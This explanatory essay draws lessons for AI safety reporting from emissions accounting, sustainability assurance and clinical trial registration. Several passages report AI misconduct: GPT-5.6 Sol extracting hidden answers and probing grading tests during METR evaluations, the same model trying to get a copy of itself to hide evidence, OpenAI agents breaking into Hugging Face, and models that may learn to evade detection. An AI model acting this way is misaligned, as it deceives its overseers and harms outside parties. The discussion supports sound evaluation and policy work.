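The World Resources Institute (WRI), an American environmental group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a coalition of international companies, launched the Greenhouse Gas Protocol in 1998. GHG Protocol's *About Us* describes a steering group that included the conservation group WWF and the oil company Shell. More than 350 people worked on the first edition of the corporate standard, according to FMLink's *WRI, WBCSD release new reporting standard for greenhouse gas emissions* (2001). At the time, companies had no generally accepted way to account for their emissions.

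Using the standard was voluntary at first. A participant quoted in WRI's *Greenhouse Gas Protocol* recalls that companies joined voluntary programmes to improve their reputations, and that their competitors followed so as not to fall behind. Disclosure rules later incorporated the standard. The ISSB's climate standard, IFRS S2, requires companies to measure emissions by the Protocol's method unless a regulator requires another, and California's SB 253 names the Protocol in the text of the law.

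### One unit for several gases

A company that burns natural gas emits carbon dioxide, and its pipes may also leak methane. Adding the tonnes of the two gases together would be misleading, because methane traps far more heat per tonne. Most of it also breaks down within a few decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

The Protocol converts every gas into carbon dioxide equivalent, using factors published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. The factor for methane is the heat that a tonne released today will trap over a set period, divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide will trap over the same period. For methane from fossil fuels, it is about 30 over 100 years and about 83 over 20 years. The choice of period can change which of two companies looks worse:

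| Yearly emissions, in tonnes | Gas company | Trucking company |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Methane | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Carbon dioxide equivalent over 100 years** | **40,000** | **50,000** |
| **Carbon dioxide equivalent over 20 years** | **93,000** | **50,000** |

Scientists can calculate both factors, but the science doesn't determine which to use. The 100-year factor gives heat trapped in the 99th year as much weight as heat trapped next year, and ignores heat trapped after the 100th. Someone who fears severe damage in the next few decades has good reason to prefer the 20-year factor. In 1990 the IPCC offered periods of 20, 100 and 500 years without recommending any of them. Governments chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and company reporting adopted the same period. A reader who sees only "40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent"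 can't tell that the figure depends on this choice.

### Three scopes

The Protocol also sets boundaries, which it calls scopes, to determine which emissions belong to which company. Take an imaginary company that runs a chain of bakeries:

- Scope 1 covers emissions from things the company owns or controls. Its gas ovens emit 3,000 tonnes a year and its delivery vans 1,000.
- Scope 2 covers the generation of the energy it buys. It uses 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, and the local grid emits 0.3 tonnes for each, which makes 3,000 tonnes.
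- Scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain and among its customers, from the wheat fields and dairy farms to the toasters. This comes to about 30,000 tonnes.

The same tonne can appear in several companies' reports, since the bakery's Scope 2 emissions are the power station's Scope 1 emissions. This overlap is deliberate, because both companies can help reduce those emissions. However, adding up the totals of different companies counts some emissions twice.

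Scopes also make it harder for a company to make its report look better by moving emissions elsewhere. If the bakery sells its vans and hires a delivery firm, its Scope 1 emissions fall by 1,000 tonnes even though the deliveries haven't changed. A reader can spot this only if the bakery also reports Scope 3, which the corporate standard leaves optional.

### Estimates and certificates

Scope 3 figures are often little better than guesses. The bakery can measure the gas it burns but not the fuel a farmer burns, so it multiplies what it spends on an ingredient by the average emissions per dollar. If it spends $20 million on flour and the average in one database is 0.5 kilograms per dollar, the flour accounts for 10,000 tonnes. The average in another database might be 0.8 kilograms, which gives 16,000 tonnes. Because the estimate is based on spending, it rises if the bakery switches to a cleaner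 supplier that charges more.

Investors often buy emissions figures from data providers, which fill gaps with estimates. Timo Busch, Matthew Johnson and Thomas Pioch compared several providers and found their figures much more consistent for Scopes 1 and 2 than for Scope 3. Quyen Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that Scope 3 totals differed considerably among three of the largest providers, Bloomberg, Refinitiv and ISS. Lena Klaaßen and Christian Stoll (2021) estimated that technology companies' own reports omitted half of their total emissions.

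Scope 2 has a different problem. A wind farm can receive a certificate for every megawatt-hour it produces and may sell the certificate separately from the electricity. If the bakery buys 10,000 certificates, it can report Scope 2 emissions of zero under one of the Protocol's two methods while still drawing the same power from the same grid. If the wind farm already existed and would have run anyway, the purchase lowers the bakery's reported emissions without reducing actual emissions.

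Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, argue that certificates are unlikely to reduce actual emissions. They studied 115 companies whose climate goals had been approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, a partnership of non-profit groups. Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions* reports that certificates accounted for most of the reduction in these companies' Scope 2 emissions from 2015 to 2019. The companies reported that their combined Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by about 30%, but the real fall was closer to 10%, according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*. Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports that if the accounting rules stayed the same, 42% of the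 companies' pledged Scope 2 cuts would not be real either.

Some certificates may do more good, such as those in a long-term contract that helps a developer borrow money for a new wind farm. A follow-up study, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025), found that stricter rules would improve the results of a small group of companies that had replaced doubtful certificates with valid ones but got no credit for it under the existing rules.

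### A slow revision

In 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed that a certificate should count only if the electricity was generated in the same hour the buyer used it and on a grid that could deliver it to the buyer. The proposal drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries (GHG Protocol, 2026). Respondents generally supported greater accuracy but disagreed about how to account for renewable energy. The Protocol is now considering several reporting methods. One proposal would have companies report separately on their physical emissions, the emissions tied to certificates and similar contracts, and the effect of their actions on emissions in the wider world. The bakery could still report its certificates, but it would also have to report the emissions from its power supply.

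The Protocol is also merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), its partner since September 2025. The two organizations plan to consult the public on a joint draft in the second quarter of 2027. OneStop ESG reports that publication is due in the fourth quarter of 2028 and that the partners shelved a separate draft of the corporate standard, which had been due in 2026. The last full revision of the corporate standard dates from 2004. AI developers have released several generations of models in less time than this revision will take.

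### Does AI risk have a unit?

The most natural unit for AI risk would be expected deaths, as in the example of the imaginary pandemic, but nobody can calculate these with any confidence for a new model. The IPCC's conversion factors are based on measurements of how gases absorb heat. There is no comparable science for working out how many percentage points on a hacking test are as dangerous as one point on a biology test.

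The nearest candidate for a common unit is the "time horizon" calculated by METR, the evaluation organisation. Its scale is easy to grasp, and it covers models from 2019 onwards. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the task, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

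The curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b determines how steeply the chance falls. If b is 1, a model with a four-hour time horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

One of the method's main authors at METR (2026) warned in January against overinterpreting it. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Time horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

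### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it.

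The result depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that determine where the curve crosses 50%. The two higher figures are also far longer than any of METR's roughly 230 tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR considers none of the three results robust.

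Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do within the rules, while counting it as success measures what it can achieve by any means, which may matter more to someone worried about a model that breaks rules. METR concluded from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend, not from the time horizon, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

METR has since changed its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that the November update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the words "getting harder to measure".

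Figures from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of around three hours, well below the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. METR tested different tasks, so its measurements of those tasks could still be right.

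### Capability and risk

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would show what a model can do, not how much harm it is likely to cause. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't show the likelihood of an AI takeover. If someone stole a model's weights and ran the model without the developer's filters, its time horizon would stay the same, but the danger to the public would rise sharply.

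The measure also leaves out skills that matter for some risks. A model that can't manage a long programming project might still help a novice make a pathogen.

Low capability limits some dangers. METR focused on capability because it thinks today's models would struggle to cause a catastrophic loss of control even if they tried. A low score can therefore be reassuring about that risk, but a high score doesn't show whether the model's intentions and the developer's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, for pacing AI development, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it has the same limitation.

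Counting bad behaviour wouldn't solve the problem either. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR warns that if future models seem to misbehave less often, they may only have learned to avoid detection. Greenhouse gas reporting doesn't face this problem with the factories it measures, though their managers might learn to hide emissions.

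### Scopes for AI

The Protocol's boundaries transfer to AI better than its unit, because a developer can say where its models are in use without reducing the danger to one number. An AI version could look like this:

| Scope | What it covers | What the developer could report | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal use, including AI research | Tasks agents do without help, their permissions, incidents | The developer |
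| 2 | The developer's own products, such as its chatbot | Dangerous requests blocked, accounts banned, safeguards that failed | Mostly the developer, within privacy limits |
| 3a | Products that customers build on the model | Safeguards customers can change, incidents they report | Customers and cloud companies, with part of it visible to the developer |
| 3b | Copies of weights the developer has released | Tests with the safeguards removed, known downloads | Nobody has all of it |

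An incident's scope should depend on who controls the model, not on where the harm occurs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The victim was another company, but the incident belongs in Scope 1 because OpenAI was running the agents.

Scope 1 should be the easiest to report, but outsiders depend on the developer for almost all the information. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's own AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the evidence METR found most convincing. OpenAI, which publishes some figures about its internal use of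 AI, argues that the law should require developers to track and report how much AI speeds up their research.

In the AI equivalent of Scope 3, a developer that serves customers directly may see their requests but not what they do with the answers. When customers reach the model through a cloud company, the developer may not see the requests at all. Once it has published the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machines. If a law demanded precise totals, developers would probably report rough estimates, like those made by multiplying flour purchases by an average. The law could instead require developers to say which uses they can observe and to pass on serious incidents that customers report to them.

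The entries in these scopes can't be added together the way tonnes of emissions can. But reporting all of them would make it harder for a developer to look safer by moving a risky use from its own chatbot to a customer's product, as the bakery could with its vans.

### Starting with a bad measure

The Protocol's history supports starting early. The first edition was incomplete, and the factor for methane has risen from 21 in the Kyoto rules to about 30 today. Companies still built up years of records, and their published figures allowed researchers to find the flaw in the certificates. A poor measure can also show a trend. METR notes that it hardly matters whether GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a time horizon of half a second or three seconds, because later models improved on it so much.

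The main argument against a common measure is that people will aim for the number. Certificates let companies reach their climate targets without cutting emissions. In AI, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for the longest time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time, so one or two more successes could raise a score significantly. It argues that developers already train heavily on the same kinds of task, though it doesn't accuse them of training for METR's chart.

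A safety law that required stronger security for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours would reverse the incentive, because developers would want low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold if its cheating counted as failure or was left out, and above it if the cheating counted as success. A developer allowed to choose how cheating is counted could avoid the security requirement without changing the model.

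These arguments support using the time horizon to follow the industry's progress, but not as the sole trigger for a legal duty. A reporting rule could require all three figures, their intervals and the share of attempts that involved cheating, just as the Protocol's proposed statements would separate physical emissions from certificates. This would prevent developers from picking the most convenient scoring method, though they could still train for the test.

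## Limited and reasonable assurance in sustainability reporting

A company can be careless in applying a standard method for measuring emissions, so many large companies pay an outside professional to check their emissions figures and other sustainability claims. They can choose "reasonable" assurance, which takes about as much evidence as an audit of accounts, or "limited" assurance, which is a lighter and cheaper check.

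### What each level requires

The main international rules come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on almost anything except past financial results. A newer standard, ISSA 5000, covers only sustainability reports. It takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

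A practitioner who checks a report always runs some risk of approving it despite a material error. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce this risk to an "acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the risk can be higher, but the check must still raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". ISAE 3000 gives no number for either level because the IAASB considers assurance hard to quantify.

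The amount of work behind limited assurance can therefore vary widely. One practitioner may do barely enough for the assurance to be useful and another almost enough for reasonable assurance, yet both will write the same conclusion. Practitioners must summarise what they did so that readers can judge how much to rely on the conclusion.

### One factory, two checks

A hypothetical factory that burns natural gas reports that its annual carbon dioxide emissions fell from 50,000 to 40,000 tonnes, although it produced as much as before. Its managers explain that they replaced an old boiler, but the new boiler saved only 2,000 tonnes. The factory still emitted the other 8,000 tonnes but did not count them, because somebody left a gas meter out of the spreadsheet.

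The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) works through a similar case, in which a company's water use has dropped. At either level of assurance, the practitioner would notice the drop and ask the managers about it. For limited assurance, the practitioner decides whether the managers' answer is good enough. In the boiler case, the practitioner might ask for the invoice and, because it is genuine, would probably accept the 40,000 tonnes.

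For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must get further evidence for the managers' answer and consider separately whether the figure is accurate and whether it is complete. The invoice proves that the factory bought a boiler, but not that the boiler caused the whole fall. So the practitioner would also check the gas supplier's bills, which show that the factory burned enough gas to emit 48,000 tonnes.

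| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with production | Have emissions moved in a plausible direction? | Are they close to a calculated figure? |
| Managers' explanations | More evidence only if the answer leaves doubt | More evidence always |
| The factory's own controls | Seldom tested | Tested where other evidence isn't enough |
| Conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the figure is materially wrong." | "In our opinion, the figure is correct in all material respects." |

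Under limited assurance, a practitioner who believes that a figure may be materially wrong must keep investigating until the doubt is settled. But the practitioner examines less evidence than under reasonable assurance, and so has fewer chances to notice a reason for doubt.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 factories draft reports with a material error, and that they correct every error the practitioner finds. If limited assurance finds half the errors, 10 of the published reports will still be wrong. If reasonable assurance finds nine in ten, 2 will be.

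### What companies buy

The accounting bodies IFAC and AICPA & CIMA survey the sustainability reports of the largest companies every year. The latest survey covers 1,400 companies in 22 jurisdictions (Morrison, 2026, *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve*). In 2024, 97% of them published some sustainability information and 75% obtained assurance on at least part of it (The Trusted Professional). The share with assurance was 51% in 2019, the first year the surveys cover. AICPA & CIMA (2025) described most of the assurance "then and now" as "of limited scope".

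IFAC (2026) found that 59% of the companies with assurance used an audit firm, and the rest used other providers, such as consultants. People who aren't accountants can use ISSA 5000 if they follow strict ethics rules and their firms follow quality control rules.

The 75% figure overstates how much of the reporting practitioners have checked, because a company counts even if the practitioner checked a single number. One of the sample reports in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) covers only two sections of text and the company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions. A company's choice of what to have checked can also mislead readers. The IAASB gives the example of a mining company that reports on some of the United Nations' development goals but omits the one on marine life, although its mines may be polluting the water. The practitioner must consider whether that omission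 is appropriate. An AI developer could similarly seek assurance only for the tests on which its model looked safe.

### The EU drops the second step

The EU's sustainability reporting directive, the CSRD, originally treated limited assurance as a first step. The European Commission was supposed to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if it found that this was feasible for companies and auditors. In January 2025 the IAASB noted that most jurisdictions that required assurance, or were moving towards requiring it, were starting with limited assurance and intended to go further.

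A month later the Commission proposed to abandon the second step, so that companies could be sure it would not raise their assurance costs. The Omnibus package of February 2026 dropped the step, which leaves limited assurance as the baseline indefinitely, according to ciferi, a website for auditors. The European Ombudsman had meanwhile criticised the Commission for preparing the Omnibus without proper consultation or a full assessment of its effects.

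The Commission's concern about cost was reasonable, since checking every statement in a long sustainability report as thoroughly as financial accounts would be expensive. But the same package exempted all but the largest companies, which can best afford a fuller check. Investors may also expect sustainability figures to be as reliable as audited accounts.

The EU could have required reasonable assurance for some parts of a report and limited assurance for others, since both standards allow a practitioner to combine the two. For example, a law could require reasonable assurance for emissions from a company's own boilers, which can be checked against fuel bills, and limited assurance for rough estimates of its suppliers' emissions.

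### A claim about biological weapons

ISAE 3000 could already apply to AI safety reports, because it isn't tied to any subject. Take a developer's claim that its new model does not meet the threshold for biological weapons uplift, meaning that it doesn't give a novice significant help in making such a weapon. The two conclusions could read:

- **Limited:** "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the model meets the developer's threshold for biological weapons uplift."
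- **Reasonable:** "In our opinion, the model does not meet the developer's threshold for biological weapons uplift."

Before giving limited or reasonable assurance, the practitioner needs criteria precise enough for two competent people to apply in roughly the same way. "Significant help" is too vague. A workable threshold might be that novices with the model complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless laboratory task as novices with only the internet. The IAASB says that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a developer can't choose limited assurance to avoid setting precise criteria.

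| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A written, measurable threshold | The same threshold |
| Access | Test reports, scores and the staff who ran the tests | Also full logs, records of abandoned tests, staff who disagreed, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests |
| Tests | Compare scores with those of earlier models; re-mark a sample of answers | Also rerun the main tests, try to get better performance from the model, check whether it recognises tests, and repeat the trial with novices |

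Suppose the new model is more capable than its predecessor in most subjects but scores lower on biology. The developer explains that it removed some biology papers from the training data. As with the factory's boiler, this could be true without explaining the whole drop in the score. A practitioner giving limited assurance might accept the explanation. One giving reasonable assurance would read the logs, and might find that the model refused a third of the questions and that the developer counted each refusal as wrong. Someone who got around the refusals could learn much more from the model than its score suggests.

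The standard implies that a claim this serious needs reasonable assurance. According to the IAASB, a wrong conclusion can have such grave consequences for readers that no lower level of assurance is meaningful. But reasonable assurance may not be possible yet, because nobody knows how to establish that a model couldn't do better with more skilful prompting or training. A practitioner who can't establish this could not give a clean conclusion, and neither could an auditor of accounts in the same position.

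Developers and practitioners could avoid this problem by separating the test results from the conclusion drawn from them. A practitioner could give reasonable assurance that the developer tested the released version, reported every run and scored the answers by its stated rules. Omissions count as misstatements under ISAE 3000, so this assurance would cover tests the developer left out. The practitioner could then give limited assurance, or none, on whether the model meets the threshold. Readers would know that the results are genuine but that their interpretation is still uncertain.

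### Four levels for AI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company's private information and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Frontier AI generally, as a starting point |
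| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the company's systems and decision-making more fully | Nobody yet |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Nobody yet |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best current practice, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. Auditors would need access to such things as the model's internals, the training process, staff, and records of how the company uses its computing power. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

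The four levels correspond only loosely to limited and reasonable assurance. AAL-1 resembles limited assurance, because the auditor depends mostly on what the company provides. Reasonable assurance probably falls between AAL-2 and AAL-4. Reasonable assurance doesn't rule out deception, and the IAASB's model reports warn that practitioners are more likely to miss fraud than honest errors, since fraud can involve forgery and collusion. AAL-4 therefore demands more than an ordinary financial audit.

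Limited and reasonable assurance describe how much evidence supports one conclusion, however narrow. A practitioner could give reasonable assurance on a single test score without looking at the rest of the company. The AALs combine the strength of the evidence with the breadth of the audit, so they are easier to use as a target but harder to apply to a particular sentence in a safety report.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. Sustainability assurance has less need for this because it usually covers a year that has already ended.

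Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could benefit from more auditing. That is a reason to examine their recommendations carefully, but they are open about how little auditors can currently establish.

### Does a light check mislead?

The main objection to limited assurance is that it makes a report look more trustworthy than it is. In the 100-factory example, a limited check reduces the number of wrong reports from 20 to 10, but a reader who mistakes it for a full audit will expect only 2. This mistake would be more dangerous with AI, because a company might give a model access to sensitive systems after reading that independent experts had checked its safety report. A developer that can advertise a limited check also has less reason to pay for a thorough one.

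Defenders of limited assurance reply that nobody can start with reasonable assurance, because companies first have to keep records that an outsider can check and practitioners have to learn the subject. This is plausible for AI, where some developers may not keep complete logs of abandoned tests and few people know how to audit a dangerous-capability test. A limited assurance review would expose the missing logs, and the developer could start keeping them before the next model.

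Sustainability reporting only partly supports this reply. Assurance has spread to many more companies, but the EU abandoned its planned move from limited to reasonable assurance. The move was easy to drop because it depended on a study and a further decision by the Commission. An AI law could instead set a date on which reasonable assurance of test records becomes compulsory unless legislators vote to stop it. Until then, the law could require developers to state, wherever they mention the check, the level of assurance and the most important things the practitioner did not examine.

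## Clinical trial registration

An outside practitioner usually checks a report after the developer has decided which results to put in it. Medicine had the same difficulty with clinical trials, which test treatments on patients. Drug companies and researchers saw their results first and often published only the favourable ones. Most of them now have to enter a trial in a public register before or soon after the first patient joins, so outsiders know that a result is due. (This has nothing to do with a securities registration statement.)

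### The missing antidepressant trials

Counting unpublished trials requires a full list of the trials that took place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for drugs sold in the United States, because a company seeking approval must tell the agency in advance which trials it will rely on and how it will analyse them, and must later submit all the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the results published in medical journals.

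| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared to show that the drug worked. The FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's verdict, the planned main result had shown no clear benefit, so the articles highlighted a different one. Nine of them left out the planned result altogether.

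The drugs still did better than a placebo on average, but the journals overstated the benefit by about a third. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, measured as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by how much patients' scores vary. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them. A register helps in either case because it shows that the trial took place.

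### A lawsuit and an ultimatum

Congress ordered a public register of clinical trials in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Public Citizen, a consumer group, notes that the law covered only trials of treatments for "serious or life-threatening" conditions and that the register didn't hold results. According to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, the FDA found that between May and July 2004 drug companies had registered only 66% of the trials they were supposed to, compared with 95% for trials funded by the government's National Institutes of Health.

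In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for fraud. CBS News' *NY State Sues Drug Giant* reports that Spitzer accused the company of suppressing four studies of its antidepressant Paxil in children. According to the lawsuit, Paxil had worked no better than a placebo in young people and might have made some more likely to think about suicide. California Healthline's *New York Attorney General Files Suit Against GlaxoSmithKline* cites a report that the lawsuit was the first to argue that suppressing negative trial results was illegal.

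The law firm Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) points out that GlaxoSmithKline had given the FDA the results of all its trials in children and had presented some of the unfavourable ones at medical conferences. So the regulator knew things that most doctors prescribing the drug did not. The European Code of Practice for AI allows a similar gap between what the AI Office sees and what the public sees.

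The company settled within three months. It paid $2.5 million, a small sum for one of the world's largest drug makers, and agreed to post summaries of all its studies since December 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*.

Medical journals then did much more to change the industry. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose 11 member journals included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its members would stop considering unregistered trials for publication. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* required that, for any trial starting after 1 July 2005, researchers register it before enrolling the first patient. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. The rule exempted early trials that mainly test whether a drug is toxic or how the body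 processes it.

ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the rule, 22,714 a month after it took effect and more than 40,000 by April 2007, according to ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration*. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Deborah Zarin, who ran the register, said experts had long called for registration but the "avalanche" began only with the editors' announcement.

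The editors could achieve this because they controlled publication in leading journals, which academics need for promotion and companies use to persuade doctors. The sanction was also easy to apply, since an editor only had to ask for a registration number. A researcher who had forgotten to register couldn't fix this once patients had joined.

### What an entry fixes

A register is useful only if its entries are specific. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) adopted a list of 20 items drawn up at the World Health Organization. They include the treatment and what it will be compared with, who can take part, the target number of patients, the funder, and the planned start date.

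The most important item in a registration is the primary outcome, the one result that the trial is designed to measure. The researchers must also state when they will measure it, for example "blood pressure at 12 months". Suppose they test a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. The chance that at least one will show a significant difference is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so researchers who can choose the primary outcome afterwards will often be able to report that the drug works. If they have registered one primary outcome, the chance of a false positive on it is 5%. They can still report the other nine, but readers will know to treat them with more caution.

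Researchers may change an entry, but the register keeps the old versions. Anyone can therefore compare the original plan with the published article and catch outcome switching, in which researchers replace the planned outcome without saying so.

Many early entries in trial registries were too vague. De Angelis and colleagues complained that some companies had written "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that companies had left the primary outcome blank in 24% of the 2,670 studies they registered in those months. Journal editors did not always check registrations. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials that leading journals had published in 2008. Fewer than half had been registered before the trial ended and with a clear primary outcome, and more than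 a quarter had not been registered at all.

### The 2007 law and its unused fines

Journal editors could not compel a company to publish, so in 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires results as well as registration. Whoever is responsible for a trial of a drug or medical device must register it within 21 days of the first patient joining. They must post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, though they can get more time if the product isn't yet approved. The law exempts the earliest-stage drug trials. If results are still missing 30 days after the FDA sends a formal notice, the agency can fine the responsible party up to $10,000 a day.

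The detailed rules took effect only in January 2017. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) then checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported by September 2019. Compliance had not improved since mid-2018. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because the companies have staff who deal with regulators full time.

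The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. In the law's first 17 years the agency sent only a handful of these notices and announced no fines. An organisation that ignored a notice for a year could in theory have owed more than $3 million. The agency's informal warnings worked better. Reshma Ramachandran, Christopher Morten and Joseph Ross (2021) found that most recipients of a preliminary letter soon submitted the missing results. But the FDA had sent only a few dozen of these letters, although well over a thousand trials were overdue.

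The journals changed behaviour within months even though they could not fine anyone, while more than a third of results were still missing under the FDA, which could impose large fines. The journals' sanction applied automatically when a researcher wanted to publish. To impose a fine, the FDA had to find the offender, write to them, wait and start proceedings.

Enforcement of the American AI laws mostly resembles the FDA's fines, since an attorney general has to notice a bad report and decide to act. New York's disclosure statement is closer to the editors' rule, because a large developer can't deploy a frontier model in the state without a current one on file. The new office could also ask for the registration numbers of the developer's safety tests, if its rule-making power extends that far.

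### Did registration make results more honest?

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

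Registration may not have caused this change. Ordinary heart care improved over the same decades, so a new treatment had less room to improve on it. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Because all the registered trials came later, Kaplan and Irvin could not separate the effect of registration from other changes over time. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some outcome other than the main one. Without registration, researchers could have presented many of these trials as successes, as happened in the 11 antidepressant articles.

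Reporting of antidepressant trials also improved. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Researchers had published 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the journals exaggerated the benefit by half as much. The newer trials were also about three times larger, which might have made them easier to publish whatever their results. All five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, remained unpublished. The study lists no register number for any of them, and they probably took place before the editors' rule.

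### Registering a test of an AI model

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a similar procedure for AI. The people running a test first write down why they are doing it and what they want to measure. They then choose their methods, decide how to analyse the data and draw up a project plan. Before collecting data, they submit all of this to a repository that records the date and time. The entry can be public or visible only to a regulator or reviewers. After analysing the results, they add a final report that explains any departure from the plan.

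The proposal addresses a gap in system cards. Carro and colleagues found very little information in recent cards from the largest developers about why the developers had chosen their tests, or whether they had run others that they didn't report.

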